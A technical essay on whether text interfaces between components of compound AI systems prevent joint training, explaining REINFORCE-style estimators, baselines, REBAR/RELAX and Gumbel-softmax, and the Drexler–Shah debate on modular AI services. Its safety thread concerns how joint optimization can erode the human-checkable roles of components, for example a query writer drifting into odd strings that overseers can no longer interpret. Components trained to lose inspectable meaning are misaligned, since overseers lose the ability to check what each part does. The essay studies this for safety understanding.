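# Do non-differentiable interfaces prevent the joint optimization of AI components?

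## The argument that discrete interfaces keep components separate

Many AI systems now consist of several parts that pass text to one another. For example, a chatbot that searches the web contains at least one language model (a program that produces text a fragment at a time), a search engine, and ordinary code that carries messages between the two. Engineers call this a compound AI system. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system with multiple interacting components, such as language models, simulators, code interpreters and web search.

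Engineers train a single neural network by using its errors to calculate a correction for every layer, working backwards from the output. That calculation breaks down where one component passes text to another. It therefore seems that nobody can train the components together on the quality of the final result, and that each will keep its own job, which people can inspect. If both conclusions hold, developers get a safety property with almost no extra work, just by having the components exchange plain text.

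### Parameters, gradients and a search system

A system that answers factual questions might have three components. The query writer, a language model, reads the user's question and writes a search query. For a question about when the Danube last froze at Vienna, the query might be "Danube Vienna frozen over year". A search tool then returns a handful of passages. The answer writer, a second language model, reads the question and the passages and writes the answer. The developers score the final answer 1 if it matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not.

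A component is a separately defined part that takes inputs and produces outputs. An interface is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, including the form that output must take. Here, the query must be a line of text that the search tool accepts, and the passages must fit in the answer writer's input.

Each of the two language models has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training changes to improve the model's outputs. The gradient lists how much the outputs' score would rise or fall if each parameter increased very slightly while all the others stayed the same. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the score, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

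Billions of parameters are too many to test one at a time. Backpropagation computes how much the score changes with each parameter, for all of them in a single backward pass. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies rates of change along a path. Suppose one component multiplies its input x by a parameter θ to give u, and a second multiplies u by 4 to give the score s. With x = 2 and θ = 1.5, u is 3 and s is 12. The score changes by 4 for each unit of u, and u changes by 2 for each unit of θ, so the score changes by 4 × 2 = 8 for each unit of θ. Raising θ to 1.51 should therefore raise the score by 0.08, and it does, since u becomes 3.02 and s becomes 12.08.

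If the first component instead rounds u to a whole number before passing it on, the second component still receives a 3 at θ = 1.51, and the score stays at 12. The score doesn't change until θ reaches 1.75, where u reaches 3.5, the message jumps to 4 and the score jumps to 16. The rate of change given by the chain rule is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so the gradient gives no information about the better value of θ.

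Sending text is much like rounding. At each step, the query writer computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and these probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters. The program then draws one, and the search tool receives it without the probabilities. If a small change in the parameters raises the probability of "frozen" from 60 to 61 percent, the query will most likely stay the same. An interface is non-differentiable when we cannot use the chain rule to trace small changes in the sender's parameters through it. A pathwise gradient is one computed by applying the chain rule through the message itself, as backpropagation does.

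### Three kinds of non-differentiable interface

The search system contains several places where the chain rule fails, and it fails at them for different reasons.

The query is sampled from a known distribution, so the developer training the query writer can compute exactly how probable that query was and how its probability would change with each parameter. The developer cannot compute a gradient from the score back to the query. However, the average score over many queries still varies smoothly with the parameters, even though individual queries change abruptly from one wording to another. For example, a query writer might choose between two queries, one that always leads to a right answer and one that never does. If it sends the good query with probability p, the average score is p, which varies smoothly with the parameters.

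A few lines of code connect the query writer to the search tool, and they form a fixed hard step. A parser extracts the text between two markers and discards the rest, so if the closing marker is missing, no query is sent. Later, a threshold may drop every passage with a relevance score below 0.7, so the answer writer receives a passage scoring 0.71 but not one scoring 0.69. These steps are deterministic, so there is no probability to differentiate, and their rate of change is zero or undefined, as with rounding. However, the developer has the code, can see where the jump is, and can substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the derivative. Lee and colleagues include such switches in their general description of compound systems, where each possible link between two components has a yes-or-no function that determines from the system's current state whether the link is active.

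A search engine run by another company is a closed receiver, meaning that the developer can only send it input and read its output. A paid API (a service that a program calls over a network) and a person who reads a message and replies are also closed receivers. A closed receiver may still be differentiable inside. For example, the owner of a commercial language model behind an API could backpropagate through it, but an outside developer cannot, because the owner keeps the parameters private. This barrier comes from a lack of access, so a change of ownership or contract terms could remove it without any advance in mathematics.

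Joint optimization means adjusting two or more components to improve one measure of the whole system's result. It does not require every component to be adjustable. For example, a developer who cannot change a closed search engine can still change the query writer before it and the answer writer after it, and can judge both by the final answer.

### The argument, step by step

Modularity matters for safety. Here it means that people can state and check each component's role without using the system's final score. For example, the query writer's role might be to turn the user's question into a search query that asks for the same fact. A reviewer can check this by comparing a hundred questions with their queries, without looking at any final answers. Suppose instead that the query writer came to produce odd strings that happen to make this particular search engine return passages this particular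 answer writer handles well. The final score might be excellent, but the reviewer could no longer say what the query writer does.

The argument that discrete interfaces prevent this runs as follows.

1. Joint optimization needs the gradient of the system's result to reach every component.
2. No gradient passes through a discrete message.
3. So components separated by discrete messages cannot be jointly optimized.
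4. A component loses its modularity only through joint optimization.
5. So discrete interfaces protect modularity.

The conclusion in (3) follows from (1) and (2) only if "gradient" means the same thing in both premises, and no single meaning makes both plausible. If it means the pathwise gradient, premise (2) is true, but one working alternative to that gradient is enough to refute premise (1). Premise (1) is most plausible if any gradient will do, but premise (2) is then false, because the average score in the two-query example has a gradient with respect to the query writer's parameters even though every message is discrete.

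Even on the generous reading, (1) needs its own evidence. Lee and colleagues define optimizing a compound system as searching for the system with the highest average performance over a set of training queries, and this definition does not involve gradients. They write each component as Y = f(X; Θ), where X is the input, Y is the output, and Θ is the parameters, which include both numbers and text, such as the instructions a developer writes for a language model. An engineer can improve a written instruction by trying variants and keeping the best.

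Score-function estimators multiply the outcome by the gradient of the log-probability of the message sent. This gives the sender a usable gradient without a path through the message, which counts against premise (1) if (1) requires such a path. Methods that revise prompts by trial and comparison also test (1), since they use no gradient at all. Straight-through estimators treat the discrete step as smooth, and Gumbel-softmax estimators replace it with a smooth approximation. Both carry an approximate gradient across the interface, which challenges (2). Whether developers have used reinforcement learning to train text-linked components on one final score is a direct test of (3). Even if such training is possible, (3) may still describe a practical obstacle, depending on how many trial runs these methods need.

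Assessing (4) requires evidence about how joint training affects the meaning of messages, and about whether a component can lose its role in some other way. For example, a developer could freeze the answer writer and train only the query writer on the final score. This is not joint optimization, because only one component changes, but the query writer is still under the full optimization pressure of the final score, meaning that training systematically changes it toward whatever raises that score. The odd strings could appear here too. Step (5) then depends on comparing discrete interfaces with other arrangements, such as leaving a component frozen or training it only on its own task, since these might be what preserves the components' roles.

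Refuting a premise leaves (5) unsupported but does not show that (5) is false. A discrete interface might still slow joint training or make it unattractive, and components might stay modular for reasons unrelated to gradients.

### What the engineering papers claim

Premise (2) is common in recent work on compound systems. *TextualVerifier* (2025) states it in almost the form above when describing TextGrad, a method that improves such systems through written feedback. It says that engineers cannot apply traditional backpropagation where components communicate in natural language. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that a single network is straightforward to optimize end to end (from first input to final result) because all its layers are differentiable, whereas compound systems consist of non-differentiable components and "require novel optimization methods".

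Saying that novel methods are needed is a much weaker claim than (3). The survey classifies 26 published methods for optimizing compound systems and marks ten as requiring fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already works. The count shows that researchers treated the missing gradient as a reason to look for other ways to optimize these systems, though it doesn't prove that joint training of parameters works well, because some of the 26 methods only search over prompts or ways of connecting the components.

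*Optimas* (2025), which trains components on local rewards, makes a similarly cautious claim. It calls end-to-end optimization "fundamentally challenging" because the systems are non-differentiable. It adds that running the entire system repeatedly during optimization takes a lot of resources, which would be true even if every interface were differentiable, as long as one component were slow or charged per call.

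The strongest wording is in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The abstract calls end-to-end gradient-based methods "inapplicable" to components with non-differentiable interactions, and the introduction describes channels such as natural language as "preventing end-to-end optimization". Taken alone, these statements amount to (3). Yet a few pages later the paper gives a single loss for the whole system, with one probability term for each component, and minimizes it end to end by gradient descent. The sentence about inapplicability can therefore only mean that the standard methods cannot be used unchanged. Many readers will stop at the abstract, and they could take from it a version of the barrier argument that the rest of the paper contradicts.

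The same paper also explains why developers want joint optimization. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to get three pictures of a progressively angrier cat from DALL-E, an image generator. GPT-4 wrote three captions of rising anger, and DALL-E drew each one accurately, but in one of two runs the pictures did not show a clear progression. With a smaller pair, the language model Llama-3-8B and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, they measured a correctness rate of only 32 percent on similar tasks. Components that pass their own checks can still form a poor system, which gives developers a lasting reason to optimize them for the final measure, whatever kind of interface connects them.

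### Drexler's services and the 2019 exchange

The hope that advanced AI might stay in separate, checkable pieces is older than these papers. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that very capable AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services rather than one unified agent. These services would be a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, and developing new services would be among those tasks. Drexler argued for separation on grounds other than the barrier argument.

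In Section 15 of the report, Drexler attributes modular structure to the way people develop systems. Developers build a vision component and a planning component, then combine them in a system that needs both. A self-driving car that holds conversations would contain these along with speech recognition and semantic interpretation. Drexler observes that people who start from the picture of a single all-purpose system will instead see modularity as something to impose by cutting the system into parts. His account doesn't depend on whether the components exchange words or vectors, and the section lists the use of end-to-end learning inside structured systems among its topics for further study.

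The title of Section 17 states that end-to-end reinforcement learning is compatible with the services model. (Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards for what it does, without examples of the right output.) Drexler grants the worry behind premise (4). Systems that learn directly from reward tend to be black boxes whose parts do not line up with distinct tasks at the level of the application. If that approach scaled to very broad abilities, engineers might no longer be able to identify what a component does, separate it from the rest, and train and test it intensively.

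Drexler expects otherwise for reasons of efficiency and generality. A system with broad abilities serves many ends, and he finds it implausible that training one undifferentiated system on everything is the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Narrow components also learn more when their training isn't confined to a single application. For example, children chasing balls are much rarer on roads than on playgrounds, so a model of human behaviour trained only on road scenes may miss them. Drexler adds that distinct components can still be deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations, which leaves plenty of room for joint training.

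For the search system, the strength of this argument depends on how many products share the query writer. If a dozen products share it, tuning it to one product's answer writer would harm the other eleven, so the developer has a commercial reason to keep its role general. A company with one product and one query writer has no such reason. Drexler also does not treat separate services as safe by construction. In section 14.8 he warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he does not say that this requires joint training. This is a problem for (4) if such behaviour erodes the roles of the parts.

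Shah (2019) stated the safety benefit of separation most plainly, in a forum post summarizing Drexler's report and sharing its title, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah explained that services interact through clearly defined channels, so the system as a whole is transparent even if each service is opaque. An overseer can look at what goes into a service and work out what information it could have. This comes close to (5), but the benefit depends on the channels staying clear. Shah doubted that the arrangement would last, because experience with deep learning seemed to show that end-to-end approaches, where possible, work better than structured ones.

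In the comments below the post, a user called jvmncs asked why the choice had to be all or nothing, and why services should not be differentiable with respect to each other. jvmncs gave the example of a language-modelling service that supplies text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation system. Each would use the shared service's representation of language and send its errors back, which would improve the representation for all of them. The example also bears on the point about shared components, because many products would use the service and it would still learn from all their results at once.

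For services that are "not so neatly differentiable", jvmncs proposed describing the network as a stochastic computation graph, a diagram of calculations in which some steps are random draws and for which approximate gradients exist. On this view, modular and end-to-end systems are two ends of a spectrum, and developers could train some groups of services jointly but not others. In the same comment, jvmncs conjectured that a collection of services that fits this description, once trained end to end with approximate gradients, is equivalent to some agent that maximizes a utility function. The conjecture had no proof, and jvmncs cautioned that real collections of services probably do not fit the description usefully, or that the description would need extending to cover services that create other services.

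Shah broadly agreed and disclaimed any strict dichotomy. Shah thought the main issue in such a scenario would be opacity, because the shared representation would grow more specialized to the services that used it and harder for people to interpret as the services became more integrated. In emails that Shah quoted in the same discussion, Drexler had included opaque vector embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for meanings) and the joint fine-tuning of systems for often-repeated tasks among the ways to integrate services. All three therefore accepted that joint training across services was possible, but they differed over how far it would go and what people could still interpret afterwards.

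The message in jvmncs's main example is a vector, which people cannot read without special tools even before any joint training. In the search system, the message is a line of English. Shah's worry applies to the search system only if joint training can give the words of a query something other than their ordinary meaning while the query still looks like a query.

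## Why a sampled message does not block training: score-function estimators

Premise (2), that no gradient passes through a discrete message, is true of a single message. But developers want a system that does well on average, and the average score has a gradient, as in the two-query example. This is true for any number of possible messages.

Write m for a possible message, p(m; θ) for the probability that a sender with parameters θ sends it, and R(m) for the average score that follows. The average result is then

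J(θ) = Σ p(m; θ) R(m),

where Σ means adding up over every possible message. The sender's parameters appear only in the probabilities. R(m) might be 0.9 for one query and 0.1 for another that differs by a word, but each is a fixed number as long as the rest of the system stays the same. J is therefore a weighted average of fixed numbers with smoothly changing weights, and it has an ordinary gradient.

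For text, that gradient has too many terms to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-fragment queries, and each would need its own run of the search system. The score-function estimator instead estimates the gradient using only the messages the sender sends.

### The identity, line by line

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ, and E for an average over the messages that the sender produces.

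(a) ∇J = ∇ Σ p(m; θ) R(m)

(b) ∇J = Σ R(m) ∇p(m; θ)

(c) ∇J = Σ p(m; θ) R(m) ∇log p(m; θ)

(d) ∇J = E[ R(m) ∇log p(m; θ) ]

Line (a) is the definition of J. Line (b) takes the gradient of each term, leaving R(m) unchanged because it does not depend on θ. Line (c) uses the rule for the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p / p, to replace ∇p with p ∇log p. Each term is again weighted by p(m; θ), so the sum is an average over the sender's messages, which is line (d).

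The step from (b) to (c) leaves the value unchanged but makes it possible to estimate the gradient by sampling. The weights ∇p in line (b) add up to zero and some are negative, so the sender cannot draw messages according to them. The weights in line (c) are the probabilities with which the sender already draws its messages. To estimate the gradient, the developer runs the system N times, multiplies the score of each run by the gradient of the log-probability of the message sent, and averages the N products. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true gradient.

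Statisticians call ∇log p the score function (unrelated to the score of an answer). It gives the direction to move the sender's parameters to make the message just sent more probable. Training with the estimator therefore moves the parameters in this direction after every message, and moves them further when the result was good.

Researchers in several fields found this identity independently and gave it different names, including the likelihood-ratio method. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to neural networks and called the family of training rules REINFORCE. He proved that the average change these rules make to the parameters never points in a direction that lowers the expected reward. If all parameters share one learning rate (the factor that scales each step), the average change is proportional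 to the gradient. He had no general proof that training settles at a good solution, and in simulations the rules were usually very slow even when they succeeded.

Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, carry out the same derivation for continuous messages. An integral replaces the sum, and moving the gradient inside it requires extra conditions, which they say usually hold in machine learning. They also point out that the set of possible messages must not depend on the parameters. If a sender draws a number uniformly between 0 and θ and the reward is that number, the average reward is θ/2. The true gradient is therefore 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 on average.

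A language model gives every fragment in its vocabulary a positive probability, so ordinary sampling meets this requirement. But some generation settings sample only from the most probable fragments, and which fragments those are depends on the parameters. The proof therefore does not cover training with these settings.

### What the estimator needs, and what it can do without

The estimator needs the gradient of the sender's log-probability for the message it sent and a single number that scores the result of the run. The developer can compute this gradient by ordinary backpropagation inside the sender.

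The score-function estimator needs only the value of the result, not its derivative with respect to the message, so it still works when the result jumps abruptly from one message to the next. The receiver can therefore be a program that nobody can differentiate, inspect or change. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this estimator with the pathwise estimator, which requires the derivative of whatever comes after the message.

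The score-function estimator works for the query because a language model samples it from a distribution that the developer knows. It also works when fixed, non-differentiable steps follow the sampling. For example, if the query writer omits the closing marker, the parser sends no query and the answer will probably score 0. The parser's behaviour is part of what determines R(m), and R(m) does not need to be smooth.

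A hard step does cause trouble when nothing random comes before it. In the rounding example from the previous section, the first component computed u = 2θ, rounded it, and passed the result to a component that multiplied by 4. There is no distribution here and so no log-probability to differentiate, which means the developer has to add randomness first. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to u before rounding. At θ = 1.5, the message is then 3 about 68 percent of the time, and 2 or 4 about 16 percent of the time each. The average score now rises by about 7.9 per unit of θ, close to the 8 that the chain rule gave without rounding.

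Williams made the same point about units that output 1 when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Adding noise to the sum makes such a unit equivalent to one that outputs 1 with a smoothly varying probability. A language model that always picks the most probable fragment is also deterministic, and the developer can make the equivalent change simply by switching it back to random sampling during training.

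The noise can't be made negligible, though. With normally distributed noise, the formula for ∇log p divides by the variance, so the gradient estimates become larger and more erratic as the noise shrinks. Schulman and colleagues note that the score-function estimator, unlike the pathwise estimator, has no deterministic limit.

This training also works when the receiver is closed, because the developer only has to observe the final result. If another company runs the search engine, the query writer can still learn which queries make it return useful passages. Only the owner of a closed component could train that component this way.

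### Stochastic computation graphs

The search system has two language models with ordinary code between them, so we need a rule for whole systems as well as for one sender. Schulman and colleagues provided one with the stochastic computation graph, the framework that jvmncs suggested for AI services in the 2019 exchange. Arrows in the graph run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. A deterministic node, such as the parser, is a fixed function of the nodes that point to it. A stochastic node, such as the query or the answer, is a random draw whose probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it. Parameters and user questions are inputs, and one or more deterministic nodes hold the costs or rewards.

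Their main theorem gives the gradient of the expected total cost with respect to any parameter as the expected value of two sums added together. The first sum has a term for each random draw that the parameter influences without another random draw in between. Each term is the gradient of that draw's log-probability multiplied by the total of the costs that come after the draw. The second sum has ordinary chain-rule terms for costs that the parameter affects without any random draw in between, such as the penalty on large parameter values that many developers add to the training objective.

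The theorem holds if every step from the parameter to the first random draw on each path is differentiable, and the probabilities of that draw are too. It doesn't require differentiability after that draw, so later functions can have jumps, and no one needs to know the probabilities of later events. Schulman and colleagues describe the random draw as blocking the path. The barrier argument holds that this block stops training, but under the theorem it means the developer doesn't have to differentiate anything after the draw.

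The rule that drops passages with a relevance score below 0.7 meets the condition for some parameters but not for others. It does not interfere with training the query writer's parameters, because it applies after the query has been drawn. But if the developer also wants to learn the threshold, the condition fails. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.71 either drops a passage or does not, and no random draw comes between the threshold and that jump. The developer could fix this by keeping each passage with a probability that rises smoothly with its relevance score.

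To apply the theorem, Schulman and colleagues define a surrogate loss, a differentiable formula whose gradient is, on average, the gradient the developer wants. For each random draw, the formula contains the log-probability of the value drawn, multiplied by the costs that followed, which the software treats as constants. The developer runs the system, records what happened, writes down the formula, and passes it to standard backpropagation software. The software then computes each component's update by backpropagating within that component, without calculating anything about the search tool.

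### One reward, separate updates

The reason this works for several components at once is that the probability of a whole run is a product. For the search system, with θ for the query writer's parameters and φ for the answer writer's, it is

P(run) = p(query | question; θ) × p(passages | query) × p(answer | question, passages; φ),

where the vertical bar means "given". Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. When we take the gradient with respect to θ, the only term that survives is the log-probability of the query, and with respect to φ only the log-probability of the answer survives. The search tool's term contains neither θ nor φ, so it drops out, and it doesn't matter that nobody outside the company knows it. With R now standing for the score of this one run, the two updates follow these directions:

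query writer: R × ∇log p(query | question; θ)

answer writer: R × ∇log p(answer | question, passages; φ)

Each component needs only its own input, its own output and the shared score. Together, the two directions are an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average score with respect to all the parameters of both language models. Two companies could train their models together this way without showing them to each other, as long as they exchanged text and agreed on the score.

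This is joint optimization without a pathwise gradient. It refutes premise (1) on the only reading under which premise (2) is true, so the argument for (3) fails, at least in principle. How well such training works on real language models is an empirical question.

Backpropagation uses knowledge of how each unit affects the next to work out a whole chain of effects. Williams described how REINFORCE gives up this knowledge and only correlates variations in each unit's output with variations in the final reward. Suppose the query writer sends a useless query, but the answer writer gets the answer right without it. The reward of 1 then makes the useless query more probable. These mistakes average out over many runs, but more components add more noise, so training needs more runs.

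The same thing happens within a single message. A query of ten fragments is ten draws, and its log-probability is the sum of ten terms, all multiplied by the same final score. Williams covered this case with episodic REINFORCE, in which one reward arrives at the end of a series of steps. He reported that it was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps.

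The theorem multiplies each log-probability only by costs that come after the draw. If the developer subtracts a penalty for each search from the system's reward, the answer writer's update can leave that penalty out with no drawback, because the searches end before the answer writer starts. The penalty stays in the query writer's update, since the query may determine how many searches the system runs.

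### A sender with two messages

The size of the noise is easiest to see in a very small system. A sender with one parameter θ sends a 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ) and a 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−θ), smoothly turns any number into a probability, and at θ = 0 it gives p = 0.5. The reward is 11 for a 1 and 10 for a 0.

We can calculate the true gradient here because there are only two messages. *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization over Discrete Distributions* (Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready, 2018) gives the general formula for a single choice between two messages as p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards. At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

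Suppose we don't know the rewards and have to estimate the gradient from one message. Williams showed that the gradient of the log-probability for a sender like this is the message minus p, so it is 0.5 when the sender sends a 1 and −0.5 when it sends a 0. Multiplying this gradient by the reward gives an estimate of 5.5 or −5.

| Message | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 10.5 |
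|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 10 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.25 |

The two estimates are equally likely, and their average is 0.25, the true gradient. But each is 5.25 away from that average, so the standard deviation is 21 times the gradient, and half of the updates go in the wrong direction. Averaging over more runs reduces the error only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. To get a typical error of a tenth of the true gradient, we would need 44,100 runs.

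Nearly all of this noise comes from the 10 points that the sender gets whatever it does. If the rewards were 1 and 0, the estimates would be 0.5 and 0, with the same average and a standard deviation of only 0.25. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a cost function that always equals 100, for which the true gradient is zero but the individual estimates still vary.

The noise can also change where training ends up. When every reward is positive and nothing offsets it, each update makes the message just sent more probable, even if it is the worse one. A sender that happens to send several zeros early on becomes more likely to send zeros. Williams noted that such a sender follows a kind of biased random walk and always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse message.

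### Baselines, from a constant to a learned critic

Subtracting a baseline from the reward before multiplying reduces the noise. With a baseline of 10.5, a reward of 11 becomes 0.5 and a reward of 10 becomes −0.5. Both estimates are then exactly 0.25, as the last column of the table shows, so a single run gives the true gradient.

Subtracting a baseline b doesn't bias the estimate, because it changes the average by b × E[∇log p], and E[∇log p] = Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p = ∇Σ p. The probabilities of all messages add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so this gradient is zero. In the example, the baseline is multiplied by 0.5 half the time and by −0.5 the other half, so its contribution averages to zero.

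A baseline can remove all the noise only because this example is so simple. At p = 0.9 the average reward is 10.9, and using it as the baseline gives estimates of 0.01 and 0.81, against a true gradient of 0.09. A baseline of 10.1 would again remove all the noise. Schulman and colleagues give the general formula for the best constant baseline when there is one parameter. It averages the sampled rewards, weighting each in proportion to the square of its ∇log p, and gives 10.1 here. In practice the gain over the plain average seems to be small. Williams cites simulations in which the variance-minimizing baseline sped up learning only slightly. He also notes that with two messages, any baseline between the two rewards makes every update go in the right direction.

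The simplest constant baseline is a running average of past rewards. Williams recommended this based on experiments, because his theorem holds for every permissible baseline and gives no reason to prefer one. But a running average doesn't reflect how hard the current question is, and a score of 0 on a question the system almost never gets right provides very little information about the query.

A leave-one-out baseline deals with this. The system sends several messages for the same question, and the baseline for each message is the average reward of the others. For example, if four queries for one question lead to scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the baseline for the first query is 1/3, the average of 0, 0 and 1, so its score is 2/3 above the baseline. Each failed query has a baseline of 2/3, so its score is 2/3 below the baseline. The estimate stays unbiased because a message does not affect the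 rewards of messages drawn separately.

In the two-message example, this method needs only two draws. The estimate is 0 if the messages are the same and 0.5 if they differ. These cases are equally likely, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.25. Averaging two estimates without a baseline would give a standard deviation of about 3.7. However, the developer has to run the system several times per question, and a question on which all the runs get the same score contributes nothing to training.

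Developers can avoid the repeated runs by training another model to predict the reward. In *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019) showed how to do this for any stochastic computation graph, building on methods from reinforcement learning. They distinguish two uses of such a predictor. One is as a learned baseline, which uses only inputs that the message cannot influence, such as the user's question. If the baseline predicts a score of 0.1 for a hard question, a success counts as 0.9 and a failure as only −0.1.

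A learned critic also takes the message as input, and its prediction replaces the observed reward. In the search system, a critic could predict a score of 0.7 from the question and the query. If the baseline for that question is 0.4, the query writer's update uses the difference of 0.3, which Weber and colleagues call the advantage. The developer can make this update before the search tool and the answer writer have run. The critic's prediction also averages out the randomness in those later steps.

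A bad baseline makes the estimates noisier but leaves their average correct, by the argument above, whereas a bad critic can make that average wrong. If the critic scores a certain style of query too highly, the query writer will learn that style whether or not it leads to better answers. Weber and colleagues therefore present their methods as a way to trade bias against variance.

### Control variates that depend on the message

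A baseline cannot depend on the message, which limits how much noise it can remove. A control variate is a more general correction that can. It is a quantity c(m) that rises and falls with the reward and whose average has a gradient that the developer can calculate accurately by other means. The developer subtracts it from the reward and then adds that gradient back:

(R(m) − c(m)) ∇log p(m; θ) + ∇E[c(m)]

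If c(m) approximates R(m) closely, only the small difference R(m) − c(m) multiplies the noisy factor ∇log p. The correction at the end keeps the estimate unbiased even if c(m) approximates R(m) poorly. If c is constant, the correction is zero and the formula reduces to an ordinary baseline.

*REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) builds such a control variate from a relaxed model, which replaces the discrete message with a smooth approximation. The chain rule works in the relaxed model, so its gradient has little noise, but that gradient is slightly biased for the real, discrete system. REBAR therefore uses the relaxed model only to cancel noise and corrects for the difference. A temperature setting determines how closely the relaxed message resembles a discrete one. Because REBAR is unbiased at every positive temperature, the software can adjust this setting during training purely to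 reduce the variance.

Tucker and colleagues demonstrated the danger of bias with a sender that chooses b = 0 or b = 1 and incurs a loss of (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for 0 and 0.3025 for 1, so the best policy is always to choose 0. All the unbiased methods found this policy, but the relaxed model on its own led the sender to keep mixing the two choices. Lowering the temperature was enough to give the relaxed model an acceptable solution.

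They also trained networks with layers of 200 random binary units on images of handwritten digits and characters. REBAR had the lowest variance of the unbiased methods they compared, though each step took twice as much computation as a step of a method with a learned baseline. These experiments differ greatly from text generation, where each token is chosen from tens of thousands of options.

REBAR also requires a receiver that accepts the relaxed message and that the developer can differentiate. A search engine cannot process a query whose third word is 70 percent "frozen" and 30 percent "icy". RELAX, the method in *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017), removes this requirement by using a learned function as the control variate. Only the learned function has to be differentiable, so the developer does not need access to the search engine's internals. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning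 Systems* (2024) treats REBAR as a special case of RELAX and describes how training adjusts the learned function to minimize the variance of the gradient estimate. RELAX is unbiased because the plain score-function term already has the correct average and the terms the control variate adds average to zero.

Researchers disagree about how far these improvements go. In *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) accept that REINFORCE is unbiased, but they write that estimators of this type still do not work well in many real-world applications, and they prefer biased approximations. They study a single network with discrete variables inside it, where the developer can differentiate everything after the discrete step. A score-function estimator ignores those derivatives, so it is not surprising that methods that use them can do better. A closed search engine does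 not provide such derivatives.

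## Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax estimators

If the developer owns the receiver and can differentiate it, straight-through and Gumbel-softmax estimators can use the derivatives that the score-function estimator ignores. They replace the discrete step with a smooth one, at least when computing gradients, and apply the chain rule as if the interface were differentiable.

Premise (2) is still strictly true, because no exact pathwise gradient passes through the discrete message. But training only requires a direction that usually improves the result, and these methods often provide one, though how often depends mainly on the receiver.

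### The straight-through rule

Suppose a sender transmits one bit x, which is 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ) and 0 otherwise. The receiver turns x into a score f(x). The function f is also defined for x between 0 and 1, although the sender never sends such values.

In the forward step, the sender draws a bit and sends it to the receiver, which computes the score. In the backward step, the software calculates the slope of f at that bit. It then treats the bit as if it were p and multiplies the slope by the rate at which p changes with θ. Liu and colleagues trace this idea back to the perceptron, a neural network from the 1950s.

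For text, the message is a list with one entry per fragment in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the fragment sent and 0 everywhere else. The slope is then a list of the same length, and each entry estimates how the score would change if the sender mixed in a little of that fragment. Programmers can implement the rule in one line by sending

hard + (soft − frozen copy of soft),

where "hard" is the discrete message and "soft" is the list of probabilities. The two soft terms cancel, so the receiver gets the exact discrete message. But the software treats the frozen copy as a constant when it differentiates, so the gradient passes through the remaining soft term.

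The resulting gradient estimate is biased. Suppose p = 0.9 and f(x) = x². The slope of f is 2 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0, and p changes by p(1 − p) = 0.09 per unit of θ. The estimate is 0.18 when the sender sends a 1 and 0 when it sends a 0, so the average is 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162. The true gradient is 0.09 × (f(1) − f(0)) = 0.09. The average estimate is 80 percent too large but has the right sign, so the sender would still learn to send a 1.

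With f(x) = x − 0.5 sin(2πx), the estimate has the wrong sign too. This receiver also gives a score of 0 for a 0 and 1 for a 1, so the true gradient is p(1 − p), which is always positive. But the slope of f is 1 − π, about −2.14, at both x = 0 and x = 1, so every estimate is about −2.14 × p(1 − p), and training pushes the sender towards the worse message. Averaging over more runs would not help, because the estimates are all identical for a given p.

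The rule fails here because it uses only the slope at the message sent, but the gradient depends on the total rise between the two messages. This curve dips below 0 as x increases from 0, climbs steeply to above 1, and then falls back to 1. A receiver trained only on 0s and 1s could well behave like this, since it is trained to give the right output at those two points and its training doesn't directly constrain the slopes there.

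### Gumbel noise and temperature

The Gumbel-softmax estimator is based on the Gumbel-max trick, a method for drawing a random word. For each word i with probability p_i, the program draws a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the noise g_i = −log(−log u_i). It then adds g_i to log p_i and picks the word with the largest total. This procedure picks each word i with probability exactly p_i.

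This moves all the randomness into the noise, which doesn't depend on the sender's parameters. Once the noise is fixed, the totals vary smoothly with the parameters, and the only hard step left is picking the largest one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced that step with the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

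y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ).

Another group found the same formula independently and called the result the concrete distribution. The temperature τ sets how close the blend y comes to a single word. The table below shows the calculation for one draw, with a sender choosing among three words.

| | frozen | icy | cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
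| Log-probability | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise in this draw | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.31 | −0.10 | −2.60 |
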